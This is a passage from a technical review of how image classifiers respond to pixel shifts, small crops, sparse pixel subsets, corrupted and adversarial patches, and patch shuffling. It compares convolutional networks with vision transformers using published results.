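| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| Open-CLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 15.8 |

For DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed 2.4% of labels, and the worst one-pixel shift changed 6.6%, almost three times as many. If failures in different directions were independent, the worst-case rate would be about 9% with four possible directions and 18% with eight. The measured rate is lower than both, so the failures overlapped.

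Shifman and Weiss also report a much larger figure for one-pixel shifts, from a test of DINOv2 and open-CLIP that compares images rather than labels. They used each network's features to find the picture most similar to each test image among 1,300 images of the same class. For about 40% of the test images, at least one shift changed which picture ranked first. This is a far stricter test, because many pictures within a class are nearly equally similar.

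Their remedy needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores all smaller crops of the image, and the network receives only the crop with the highest score. Two slightly shifted copies of an image contain mostly the same crops, so the rule usually selects the same one. With one version of the rule, the worst one-pixel shift changed 1.3% of DINOv2's labels, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Minimal images in people and networks

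Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They cropped a picture or lowered its resolution step by step, as long as at least half of the viewers could name the object. They called the last recognisable version a minimal image. Reducing it even slightly further often made recognition drop sharply.

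The recognition gap measures this drop by subtracting the share of correct answers for the reduced version from the share for the minimal image. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Ullman and colleagues found a gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models tested on the same crops. They concluded that human vision uses features that current models lack.

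Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks have minimal images of their own. They ran every possible crop of 500 ImageNet validation images through three convolutional networks (VGG-16, Inception and a ResNet), which would take far too long with human viewers. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes. They looked for fragile regions, where shifting the crop by one pixel or reducing its width by two pixels changed a correct answer to a wrong one or the reverse.

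ResNet had the most fragile regions. When the crop was 80% as wide as the shorter side of the image, almost 2% of regions were fragile. At 20% of that side, which is only 4% of the area of a square image, almost 8% were. About half of these changes went from wrong to right, so the network lost a correct answer in about 1% and 4% of regions respectively. These counts include every region where at least one of the possible small changes altered the outcome. The human definition is stricter because it requires every reduction to fail. About 0.4% of regions met it at the smaller size.

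Part of the explanation could be that convolutional networks react to where an object is in the frame. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. They varied its pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response within an area and so discards some information about position. With little pooling, moving a 12-pixel picture by one pixel across a black background changed the label 75% of the time. With pooling over the whole image, this fell to 10%. But when they moved the boundary of a 12-pixel crop instead, about 65% of the regions remained fragile even with the widest pooling. Unlike moving a picture, moving a crop changes its content, because pixels leave on one side and enter on the other.

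The researchers also randomly picked 40 fragile regions from ImageNet, where a slight reduction in size changed the outcome. They showed the correctly classified crop and its misclassified counterpart to separate groups of 20 people. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 points on average between the two crops, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points. This comparison may exaggerate how much more fragile networks are than people, because the researchers had selected pairs in which a network failed on one crop, and the people chose from ten broad categories such as "dog" or "boat", which is easier than telling 1,000 classes apart.

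*Five points to check* tested how much the choice of crops affects the recognition gap. It used a search like that of Ullman and colleagues but let a network choose the crops. The network was BagNet-33, a convolutional network that can analyse images as small as 33×33 pixels. Its recognition gap was 0.99 on the pictures from the 2016 study and was also large on a sample of ImageNet. So networks too can go from near certainty to failure when a small crop shrinks further. People and networks each have a large gap on crops chosen for them and a small gap on crops chosen for the other.

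The location of the crops is better evidence that people and networks differ. For six of the pictures from 2016, Srivastava and colleagues found that the minimal regions of people and networks overlapped by less than 6%. The human regions centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while many of the network's regions contained mostly background.

*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) has the same selection problem. The researchers cropped 36 kitchen videos into ever smaller pieces and asked more than 3,000 people to name the action. They also tested Side4Video, a newer video model built on the image encoder of open-CLIP. When the crops shrank from just recognisable to unrecognisable, human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 points, depending on the action. The change in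 the model's confidence ranged from a 19-point fall to a 2-point rise.

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies on context rather than on the hands and the object they hold. That may be right, but people's answers determined where the crops stopped. The model also had little confidence to begin with for some actions. The gaps for "serve" and "peel" are almost exactly zero with almost no spread, as expected if the model was already failing on the larger crop.

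The features networks need for recognition can be quite small, even in pictures with little texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* tested networks on Sketchy, a collection of drawings. Letting the networks combine information over areas larger than 47×47 pixels had only a limited effect on performance. The researchers conclude that the features needed for reliable recognition span at most 4% to 5% of the image.

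### Sufficient input subsets

A small visible region need not be one connected piece. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for scattered pixels that are enough for a confident answer. They call a set of pixels $S$ a sufficient input subset if

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

and no smaller part of $S$ will do. Here $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ masked by the average colour, $c$ is the class that the network originally predicted and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold, such as 99%.

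The search works backwards from the full image. It tries masking each remaining pixel on its own, permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeats this until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the most important, until the confidence reaches the threshold. This finds a small subset, though not necessarily the smallest. For the 299×299-pixel images that an Inception network takes, the procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network per image. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version for ImageNet, which uses the network's gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time.

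On CIFAR-10, the average subset at 99% confidence contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. The researchers kept only the most important 5% of pixels in every test image. A ResNet18 trained on whole images classified these pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full images. When they kept a random 5% instead, its accuracy was 10.1%, no better than guessing.

Four people shown a sample of the selected remnants identified 19.2% correctly, compared with 68.2% when half of the pixels were visible. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

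Here too the network had an advantage, because the search had chosen the pixels for it. Another ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random initialization, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly, which is not much better than the people did.

On ImageNet, an Inception network needed about 9% of the pixels on average for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the labelled object, such as on the plate and table for a pizza, the bamboo for a panda, and the sky for a traffic light. Overall, they were concentrated along the image borders. The search procedure probably explains some of this concentration, because on CIFAR-10 the faster search also favoured the edges, while the original search on the same ResNet18 did not. Carter and colleagues reply that the subsets found by both searches are sufficient, which is true. This shows that the network can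 classify an image from its border pixels, but not that it does so when the whole image is visible.

### Are the remaining pixels valid evidence?

Overinterpretation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training images and fails on new ones. Carter and colleagues argue that the sparse pixels are valid statistical evidence in the benchmark. If bamboo usually accompanies pandas in both the training and the test images, a classifier that relies on bamboo will score well.

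To test this, they trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. An Inception network trained on 10% of each ImageNet image, largely from the borders, reached 71.4% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 77.2% for the pretrained network on whole images. On CIFAR-10, new networks trained on 5% of the pixels lost almost no accuracy.

There is a problem with this test, however. To select pixels from a test image, the search needs the first network's prediction for that image, and the selection may pass this prediction on. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 suggest that it does:

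| Network used to select the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New network trained on the selected 5% | Same type of network on whole images | New network on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet20 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | VGG16 | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
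| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.6% |

The scores in the last column depend more on which network selected the pixels than on which network learned from them. ResNet20 even did better on the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18 than on whole images. The most likely reason is that the choice of pixels revealed ResNet18's prediction.

Random pixels don't have this problem, and they support the claim better. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times chance. On ImageNet, an Inception network trained on a random 10% of each image reached 64.5%. Its top-five accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.7% for the network trained on selected pixels. Sparse pixels therefore contain a lot of valid evidence. But a random tenth of a 299-by-299 image is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 95-by-95 thumbnail, so some of this evidence may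 well be the ordinary shape and colour of the object.

### Small subsets and fragility

A network that can answer from 5% of an image's pixels will not necessarily fail when it loses them. Carter and colleagues' algorithm can extract several subsets from one image that share no pixels, each of them enough for a confident answer. If a network has many such subsets, its answer could be very hard to change with a tiny mask, because the other subsets would remain visible. Its sliding-mask map would be flat for the same reason as in the example of the dog's two eyes.

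Carter and colleagues are more concerned with images from a different source, where the bamboo or the sky may no longer match the class. Some of their results support this concern. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, although the network was less confident about them and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. Training and testing with a random 20% of pixels removed made the subsets larger and raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but the gain may come from training on damaged images rather than from the larger subsets.

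On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, ResNet18 kept 93% of its original accuracy with whole images, but only 77% when trained and tested on a random 5% of each image's pixels. Patterns learned from sparse pixels may therefore generalize less well to new photographs, although weak classifiers often lose more accuracy on harder images anyway.

None of these experiments changes the supposedly misleading evidence while leaving the object intact. For the traffic light, that would mean replacing the sky.

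## Replacing patches with corrupted, borrowed or adversarial content

Replacing the sky behind a traffic light with a brick wall would remove evidence and might also add evidence for another class. How far a replacement misleads a model depends on what fills the patch. A blurred copy of the original patch keeps some of its information, while pixels borrowed from elsewhere keep none of it but still look like part of a photograph. A whole object from another class adds evidence for that specific class.

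Which kind of network does better can also depend on the patch's content. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, vision transformers withstood ordinary patch corruption better than convolutional networks did, but adversarial patches fooled the transformers about twice as often.

### Corrupted copies of the same patch

Dirt on a lens or a faulty sensor often degrades part of a picture without hiding it completely. A noisy or blurred patch therefore tests whether a model can use the remaining evidence, or at least give it less weight, whereas a grey square leaves no evidence to use.

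To compare architectures fairly, Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and the smaller ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-T. The supplement to their paper, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives clean accuracies of 78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-S, and of 69.4% for ResNet-18 and 72.2% for DeiT-T. It also shows that such training choices can affect robustness. Adding two common techniques, weight standardization and group normalization, to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 barely changed its clean accuracy, from 93.4% to 93.8%, but raised the fooling rate of a single adversarial patch from 35.9% to 71.1%.

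The test with ordinary corruption used 10,000 ImageNet validation images that both models of a pair classified correctly. It applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to randomly chosen patches, one corruption at a time and at the highest severity. The table gives the fooling rates in percent, averaged over the corruptions.

| Corrupted patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
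| 32 (16% of the image) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 (49%) | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 (82%) | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 (100%) | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

With about four corrupted patches, neither kind of network lost much. DeiT-S had roughly half the fooling rate of ResNet-50 at 32 and 160 patches, and less than half at 96. This advantage shrank when the corruption covered the whole image. Going from 160 to all 196 patches raised the fooling rate by 17 points for DeiT-S but only 6 for ResNet-50, and the smaller pair showed the same pattern. The last 36 clean patches, less than a fifth of the image, therefore helped the transformers much more than the convolutional networks.

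The grid probably accounts for part of DeiT's advantage, as it did with masks, because the corrupted patches matched the transformer's tokens exactly. DeiT still had the lower fooling rates when Gu and colleagues corrupted larger squares, but these also consisted of whole tokens.

Corrupted patches seem to reduce accuracy less than blank ones. In the 2021 masking study by Naseer and colleagues, DeiT-S kept about 88% of its accuracy with half of the patches set to zero. In the study by Gu and colleagues, it kept 92.6% of its correct answers with nearly half of the patches corrupted. The comparison is rough because Gu and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, which are easier than average.

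### Borrowed pixels and foreign objects

Covering the dog's eye with a piece of the lawn hides as much as a grey square does, but the patch now has the colours and texture of a real photograph. If the model fails, it can't be reacting to a flat grey area, though it could still be reacting to the seams around the patch. Lawn is fairly neutral, but a piece of another photograph can contain evidence for a different class, as in the Stickers distortion of LAION-C. The test then also measures how easily the wrong evidence outweighs the right evidence that is still visible.

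Pasting in a foreign object is the most extreme case of this, and it raises the same problem as the "tennis ball" answer in Zeiler and Fergus's masking test. If someone pastes a cat next to the dog, the answer "cat" counts as wrong because the benchmark's only label for the image is "dog", even though the picture now contains a cat.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, which have to locate and name every object in a picture. They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another at different positions. Moving the pasted object slightly could change the name the detector gave it, and also the names of other objects in the scene. A blank mask can't reveal the first effect because it contains nothing to name. The second is a clear failure, because adding an object elsewhere in the scene doesn't change what the other objects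 are. One possible cause is the large receptive field of deep networks, which lets the pasted pixels influence the features of distant objects. Detectors may also have learned which objects usually appear together.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch tests a model against the worst content an attacker can find for a patch of a given size. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and optimised the pixels separately for each image and position. The patch could take any colours and covered exactly one cell of the transformer's grid. The fooling rates, again in percent for the same four networks, are averages over 19,600 images.

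| Adversarial patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5% of the image) | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 (2%) | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

Ordinary corruption of four patches hardly affected these models, but four adversarial patches fooled DeiT-S on every image. Both cover the same area, so the difference is due entirely to the patches' content.

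The transformers also did worse when the attacker had a harder task. Attacks on a single patch forced a specific wrong answer on 24.9% of images for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. When the changes had to be too faint for people to notice, attacking one patch fooled DeiT-T on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on about 3%. Successful attacks also took fewer optimisation steps on the transformers, averaging 294 for DeiT-S and 455 for ResNet-50.

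Most of this harm depends on fitting the patch to the image and the model. In the supplement's tests, finished patches moved to other images fooled DeiT-S on 2.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 3.5%. Patches left in their original image but shown to a different model fooled it on at most 2.2%. A small square of strange, colourful pixels therefore does little harm in itself, which also suggests that its seams cause few of the errors.

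### How self-attention could explain both results

Gu and colleagues attribute both the strength and the weakness of transformers to self-attention. In a convolutional network the filter weights are fixed after training, so a patch's weight in a sum doesn't depend on its content, whereas in self-attention it does. A transformer can therefore give a noisy patch very little weight, but an attacker can also search for pixel values that give a patch a lot of weight.

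A small calculation shows how much weight one patch can gain. Suppose a token computes its attention over 196 patch tokens that all have the same score (the scaled product of query and key). If the score of one token then rises by $r$, its weight becomes

$$w(r) = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + 195}$$

With $r = 0$, each patch has a weight of 1/196, or 0.5%. With $r = 6$, $e^r$ is about 403, so the patch's weight rises to 403/598, or 67%. Lowering the score by 6 brings the weight close to zero, but this frees only the 0.5% that the patch had before. Ignoring one bad patch can therefore improve the average only slightly, while an attacker who raises a patch's score enough can replace most of the average. This fits the results for small numbers of patches, where ordinary corruption had almost no effect on either network but adversarial patches had a very large effect.

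Making attention more even should help if attention is the weak point. Gu and colleagues divide every score by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before computing the weights. In this example, $T = 2$ would reduce the rise from 6 to 3 and the patch's weight from 67% to about 9%. They tested only temperatures up to 1.3, which would still leave the patch with a weight of 34%. Even so, the fooling rates of DeiT-S and DeiT-T fell, with little loss of clean accuracy.

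Unlike the example, real transformers compute several sets of attention weights in each layer and add the result to the token's previous state, so one captured average doesn't decide the answer by itself. The researchers' measurements also suggest a weaker effect than 67%. They calculated how strongly the score of the correct class responded to each pixel. In DeiT-S, the adversarial patch accounted for about 2% of the total response, roughly four times its share of the area. In ResNet-50, it accounted for 0.42%, slightly less than its share. The most influential pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50. These figures measure sensitivity, not attention, but they suggest that the patch hasn't taken over the whole computation.

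Comparisons with other architectures support the account better. Mixer cuts the image into patches like a vision transformer but has no self-attention. One adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin, which uses small attention windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution with attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the vision transformers. Smoothing the attention also made LeViT more robust but made almost no difference to Swin.

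The evidence that attention also protects against ordinary corruption is weaker. It comes mainly from attention maps, where DeiT attended less to corrupted patches on the object, while ResNet's feature maps hardly changed. The lower fooling rates could also come from the clean tokens alone, which corruption leaves unchanged at the input whether or not the model gives less attention to the corrupted ones.

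### The conflicting result for universal patches

Naseer and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial patches a little earlier. In their tests, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, even when the transformers had fewer parameters. Both results can be right because the two groups tested different things.

Naseer and colleagues used a universal patch, a single pattern meant to work on many images. Gu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every image, because universal patches the size of a single token fool very few images. An attacker who knows the other 195 patches in advance can exploit a transformer's attention much more precisely.

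Alignment also differs. The universal patch that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017 is made to work at varying positions, so its effect can't depend on an exact fit with the token grid. When Gu and colleagues placed their own patches at random positions, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. That is still above ResNet-50's rate, so alignment explains only part of the transformer's weakness.

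The third difference is how the models were trained. Naseer and colleagues compared DeiT models trained with heavy augmentation to the ResNet-50 whose accuracy had dropped to chance in their masking test. They also found that both transformers and other networks were much more vulnerable to the patch when trained on Stylized ImageNet than on ordinary ImageNet. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of the transformers' advantage came from the architecture.

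Gu and colleagues came closest to testing a universal patch on the matched networks when they moved patches to other images. With 16-pixel patches, DeiT-S did slightly better than ResNet-50, but DeiT-T did worse than ResNet-18. With patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, both transformers had higher fooling rates, at 13.4% for DeiT-S against 8.1% for ResNet-50, and 21.5% for DeiT-T against 10.6% for ResNet-18. The researchers hadn't optimised these patches to work on many images, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign of a general advantage for transformers. The plain transformers of that period were clearly easier to fool when the attacker knew both the model and the image.

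### A reusable set of adversarial patches

Optimising a patch for every image and model takes a lot of computation, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) therefore provides ten ready-made patches for testing new models. Each is 50 pixels wide, covers 5% of the image and is designed to make models predict one class, such as "plate", "banana" or "electric guitar". The researchers optimised the patches against three convolutional networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) while rotating and shifting them at random. They then pasted each patch into the same 5,000 ImageNet images to create a test set of 50,000.

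They report the accuracy with the patch and, separately, how often the model gives the answer the patch was designed to produce. The table shows six of the 15 networks they examined in detail. Relative accuracy can be calculated from the two columns before it, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Relative accuracy | Targeted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
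| SqueezeNet | ordinary, used to make the patches | 58.0 | 9.4 | 16 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary, used to make the patches | 69.7 | 28.9 | 41 | 43.1 |
| GoogLeNet | ordinary | 69.7 | 46.9 | 67 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | ordinary | 73.7 | 54.1 | 73 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | on attacked images | 64.1 | 48.6 | 76 | 0.3 |
| Best of the 15 | on far more data | 83.8 | 77.4 | 92 | 0.8 |

The two networks that helped to make the patches did far worse than the others. ResNet-18, one of the two, had the same clean accuracy as GoogLeNet, but it kept only 28.9% with the patch while GoogLeNet kept 46.9%. A good score can therefore mean that a network is robust, or only that it differs from three older convolutional networks. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the model directly would be more accurate, and they recommend their set as a quick first check.

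The ResNet-50 in the table was trained on images altered by another kind of attack. It almost never gave the targeted answer, but the patch still reduced its accuracy by about a quarter, perhaps by covering part of the object or disrupting the classification in some less specific way.

Pintor and colleagues also tested randomly generated patches on a larger pool of 127 networks, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of adding any patch at all. Accuracy with a random patch rose nearly linearly with clean accuracy. With the optimised patches, the networks scattered more widely around the line, and those trained on attacked images did better than their clean accuracy predicted. So the optimised patches reveal differences between models that clean accuracy doesn't predict, and they reveal far more of them than a blank or random patch of the same size.

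### The position of an adversarial patch

When Gu and colleagues optimised a patch separately for each grid cell, the fooling rate for ResNet-50 ranged from 9% in one corner to 48% near the centre. For DeiT-S it ranged from 42% to 78% and was not clearly higher near the centre. A ResNet-18 remained most vulnerable near the centre even on images whose objects were in the corners, so the usual placement of the main object in the middle of a photograph probably doesn't explain the pattern for ResNet. The researchers suggest that central pixels affect more units in a convolutional network than edge pixels do.

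A finished patch is much more sensitive to its exact position. When Gu and colleagues moved it by a single pixel, it became almost useless on both kinds of network. When they moved it by exactly 16 pixels, so that it covered the neighbouring token, it still fooled DeiT-T on about 29% of images and DeiT-S on about 8%, but it fooled both ResNets on less than 1%. They call the shifted patches highly effective, which fits DeiT-T better than DeiT-S.

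Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied position on a much finer scale. Their dataset, PatchMap, uses two patches from ImageNet-Patch, "plate" and "electric guitar", at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. They moved each patch across 2,000 ImageNet images in steps of two pixels, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions per image and about 150 million combinations of image, patch, width and position. For each combination, they recorded an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction and confidence. Each patch keeps the same pattern throughout, so for a given image, patch and width, only the position changes.

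If $V$ is the share of positions at which an image fails, PatchMap reports the share of images for which $V$ exceeds some level $q$:

$$F_q = P(V > q)$$

This curve contains both usual scores. Its value at $q = 0$ is the fooling rate at the worst position, since a single failing position is enough for an image to count as fooled. The area under the curve from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ equals the average of $V$, which is the fooling rate at a random position.

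Kimhi and colleagues also tested a simple way to find harmful patch positions without running the classifier. They used a segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to objects, then placed the patch where it covered the most object pixels. The table gives fooling rates for ResNet-50 in percent.

| Patch | Width | Coverage | Random position | On the object | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
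| Plate | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 39 | 46 | 84 |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19 | 21 | 79 |
| Plate | 10 pixels | 0.2% | not given | not given | 69 |
| Guitar | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 32 | 36 | 94 |
| Guitar | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 19 | 22 | 82 |
| Guitar | 10 pixels | 0.2% | not given | not given | 71 |

Shrinking the plate patch from 50 to 25 pixels halved the fooling rate at a random position but reduced it by only 5 percentage points at the worst position. Smaller patches therefore have fewer harmful positions, but most images still have at least one. An evaluation that tries a few random positions would miss nearly all of this vulnerability.

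Covering the object explains little of the difference between random placement and the worst position. For the large plate patch, covering the object added 7 points to the random rate, while the worst position added 45. Averaged over the six networks tested with that patch, covering the object added 5 points, less than the 8 reported in the paper's text. In their replies to the reviewers, Kimhi and colleagues say that the most vulnerable regions, which they call hot-spots, tend to lie on distinctive parts such as heads and logos. Much of an object's area isn't especially vulnerable, and a patch beside the object can also do harm by adding something new to the scene.

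The older *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found even less benefit from choosing important regions. It placed semi-transparent patches in regions of varying importance to the network, and they generally worked best when placed by the same rule as during optimisation, for example at random both times. This is consistent with PatchMap, because a rule that works on average can still miss the worst position in each image.

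PatchMap's absolute figures warrant caution. The researchers chose its two patches from ten because they had the highest worst-position rates in a trial with 50 images. The dataset also has no grey squares for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering a few pixels. This matters most at 10 pixels, where little of the original 50-pixel pattern can survive. The paper reports an 18% fooling rate on ResNet-18 for a 10-pixel plate patch at a random position. In tests by Gu and colleagues, larger patches made for other images fooled a ResNet-18 on only 3.4% of images. Different training may explain some of this gap, but probably not all.

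Some of the paper's results are also inconsistent. The average loss of confidence caused by the large plate patch is 0.63 at a random position in one table and 0.62 at the worst position in another, which is impossible if both tables used the same images. However, the large difference between random and worst positions appears for both patches and is probably real.

All of these patches are digital edits with perfectly even lighting. The revised version of *ImageNet-Patch* reports that its patches also work in the physical world. However, *REAP* (2023), which renders patches realistically on photographed street signs, found that existing attacks failed on most images. An attack's success on simpler synthetic versions of the test was a poor predictor of its success on the realistic version, and lighting and placement were among the details that mattered most.

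## Shuffling patches

Unlike masking, shuffling keeps every part of the image. Most networks classify shuffled images well when the patches are large but fail when they are small. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% of its accuracy on shuffled images cut into nine patches, but only 28% on those cut into 36. Researchers disagree about why accuracy drops between these two grid sizes, as part of a longer dispute over whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture or by shape.

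### Cutting and reassembling the image

At grid size $g$, the researcher cuts the image into $g \times g$ cells and rearranges them with a random permutation $\pi$. Images are usually 224 pixels wide, which makes each cell $224/g$ pixels wide. Some experiments permute only a subset of the cells. Grid sizes such as 3 and 6 don't divide 224 evenly, so the software has to resize the image or make some cells slightly larger.

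The content of each cell survives. If the dog's eye lies inside one cell, it is still a complete eye. The layout is lost, so the eye may now be below a paw. Contours that ran from one cell into the next, such as the outline of the dog's back, are broken. A grid has $2g(g-1)$ pairs of neighbouring cells, and after a random shuffle the average number of pairs that are still joined as before is only

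$$\frac{2(g-1)}{g+1}$$

A random shuffle keeps, on average, one of the 12 pairs of neighbouring cells intact at grid size 3, and about 1.4 of the 60 pairs at grid size 6. Even a coarse shuffle therefore destroys nearly all the connections between cells. The grid size mainly determines how large a feature can fit inside a cell.

Suppose a network looks for features in square windows $w$ pixels wide. Along each side of the image the window has $224 - w + 1$ possible positions, and each of the $g-1$ cuts runs through $w-1$ of them. As long as the cells are at least $w-1$ pixels wide, the share of windows that no cut crosses is

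$$\left(1 - \frac{(g-1)(w-1)}{224-w+1}\right)^2$$

| Grid size | Cell width | 17-pixel windows left whole | 33-pixel windows left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 pixels | 85% | 69% |
| 3 | about 75 pixels | 72% | 44% |
| 4 | 56 pixels | 59% | 25% |
| 6 | about 37 pixels | 38% | 3% |
| 8 | 28 pixels | 21% | 0% |
| 14 | 16 pixels | 0% | 0% |

Between grid sizes 3 and 6, features about 33 pixels wide go from often intact to almost always cut, while many smaller ones survive.

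### Why a transformer can be blind to the order of its tokens

For one kind of transformer, a shuffle can have no effect at all. Let $X$ be a matrix with one token per row, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The output of a self-attention layer is

$$A(X) = S X W_V, \qquad S = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_Q (X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

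where the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. If the shuffle follows the model's own token grid, it only reorders the rows, so the new input is $PX$ for some permutation matrix $P$. The scores then have their rows and columns reordered in the same way, and so do the weights, which become $PSP^\top$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix,

$$A(PX) = P S P^\top P X W_V = P S X W_V = P\,A(X)$$

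The output is the same set of tokens in a new order. The other parts of a transformer layer process each token separately, so the whole stack of layers also has this property. If the model then averages all the tokens before classifying, their order doesn't affect the prediction. The same is true if it uses a class token, which stays in place and takes weighted averages of the patch tokens.

Position embeddings break this symmetry. With the embeddings in a matrix $E$, the shuffled input is

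$$PX + E = P(X + P^\top E)$$

For a vision transformer, shuffling an image's patches is equivalent to leaving them in place and attaching the wrong position embedding to most of them. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, show that after training on ImageNet, nearby patches have similar position embeddings. Moving a patch to the next cell should therefore disturb the input less than moving it across the image. They also built a transformer whose attention weights depend only on the position embeddings, and it was competitive with the ordinary design on ImageNet. Position can therefore carry much useful information, but this result doesn't show how much an ordinary transformer depends on it.

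A misaligned grid breaks the symmetry in another way. With 14-pixel cells, for example, every 16-pixel token of the shuffled image contains pieces of four cells. The new tokens are not a reordering of the old ones, so even a transformer without position embeddings would receive a different input.

### How much order matters to trained transformers

Naseer and colleagues followed up their masking experiments with shuffling to test whether position embeddings explained transformers' tolerance of masks. These embeddings encode where each visible patch belongs, which might help a transformer infer the missing ones. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy on shuffled images than convolutional networks did. A transformer trained without position embeddings still classified reasonably well, and shuffling affected it less than the version with them. Accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid matched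 the 14×14 grid used in training, as expected from the derivation above.

They concluded that position embeddings aren't crucial for correct classification and that transformers don't use them to reconstruct the overall picture. The first conclusion is reasonable for a model trained without position embeddings. But a model trained with them may rely on them, and figures from Tao and colleagues suggest it does. The table shows the accuracy of their ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation set with all cells shuffled. Its accuracy on intact images was 81.1%. The third column, which follows from the geometry, is the share of tokens that don't straddle a border between cells.

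| Grid size | Cell width | Tokens without a border inside | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 pixels | 100% | 76.4% |
| 4 | 56 pixels | 73% | 70.4% |
| 7 | 32 pixels | 100% | 62.3% |
| 8 | 28 pixels | 33% | 51.1% |
| 14 | 16 pixels | 100% | 37.0% |
| 16 | 14 pixels | 0% | 4.1% |
| 28 | 8 pixels | 0% | 0.8% |

At grid size 14, the network receives the same patches as before, each with a different position embedding. The 44-point drop must therefore come entirely from the mismatch between patches and embeddings. Without position embeddings, shuffling would cause no drop. This result does not contradict that of Naseer and colleagues, because giving the network false position information is different from giving it none.

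Alignment with the training grid also matters a great deal. Cells of 14 and 16 pixels contain almost the same amount of the image, but accuracy was 33 points lower with the 14-pixel cells. Accuracy was higher at every grid size coarser than the training grid, and it dropped sharply when the grid was slightly finer.

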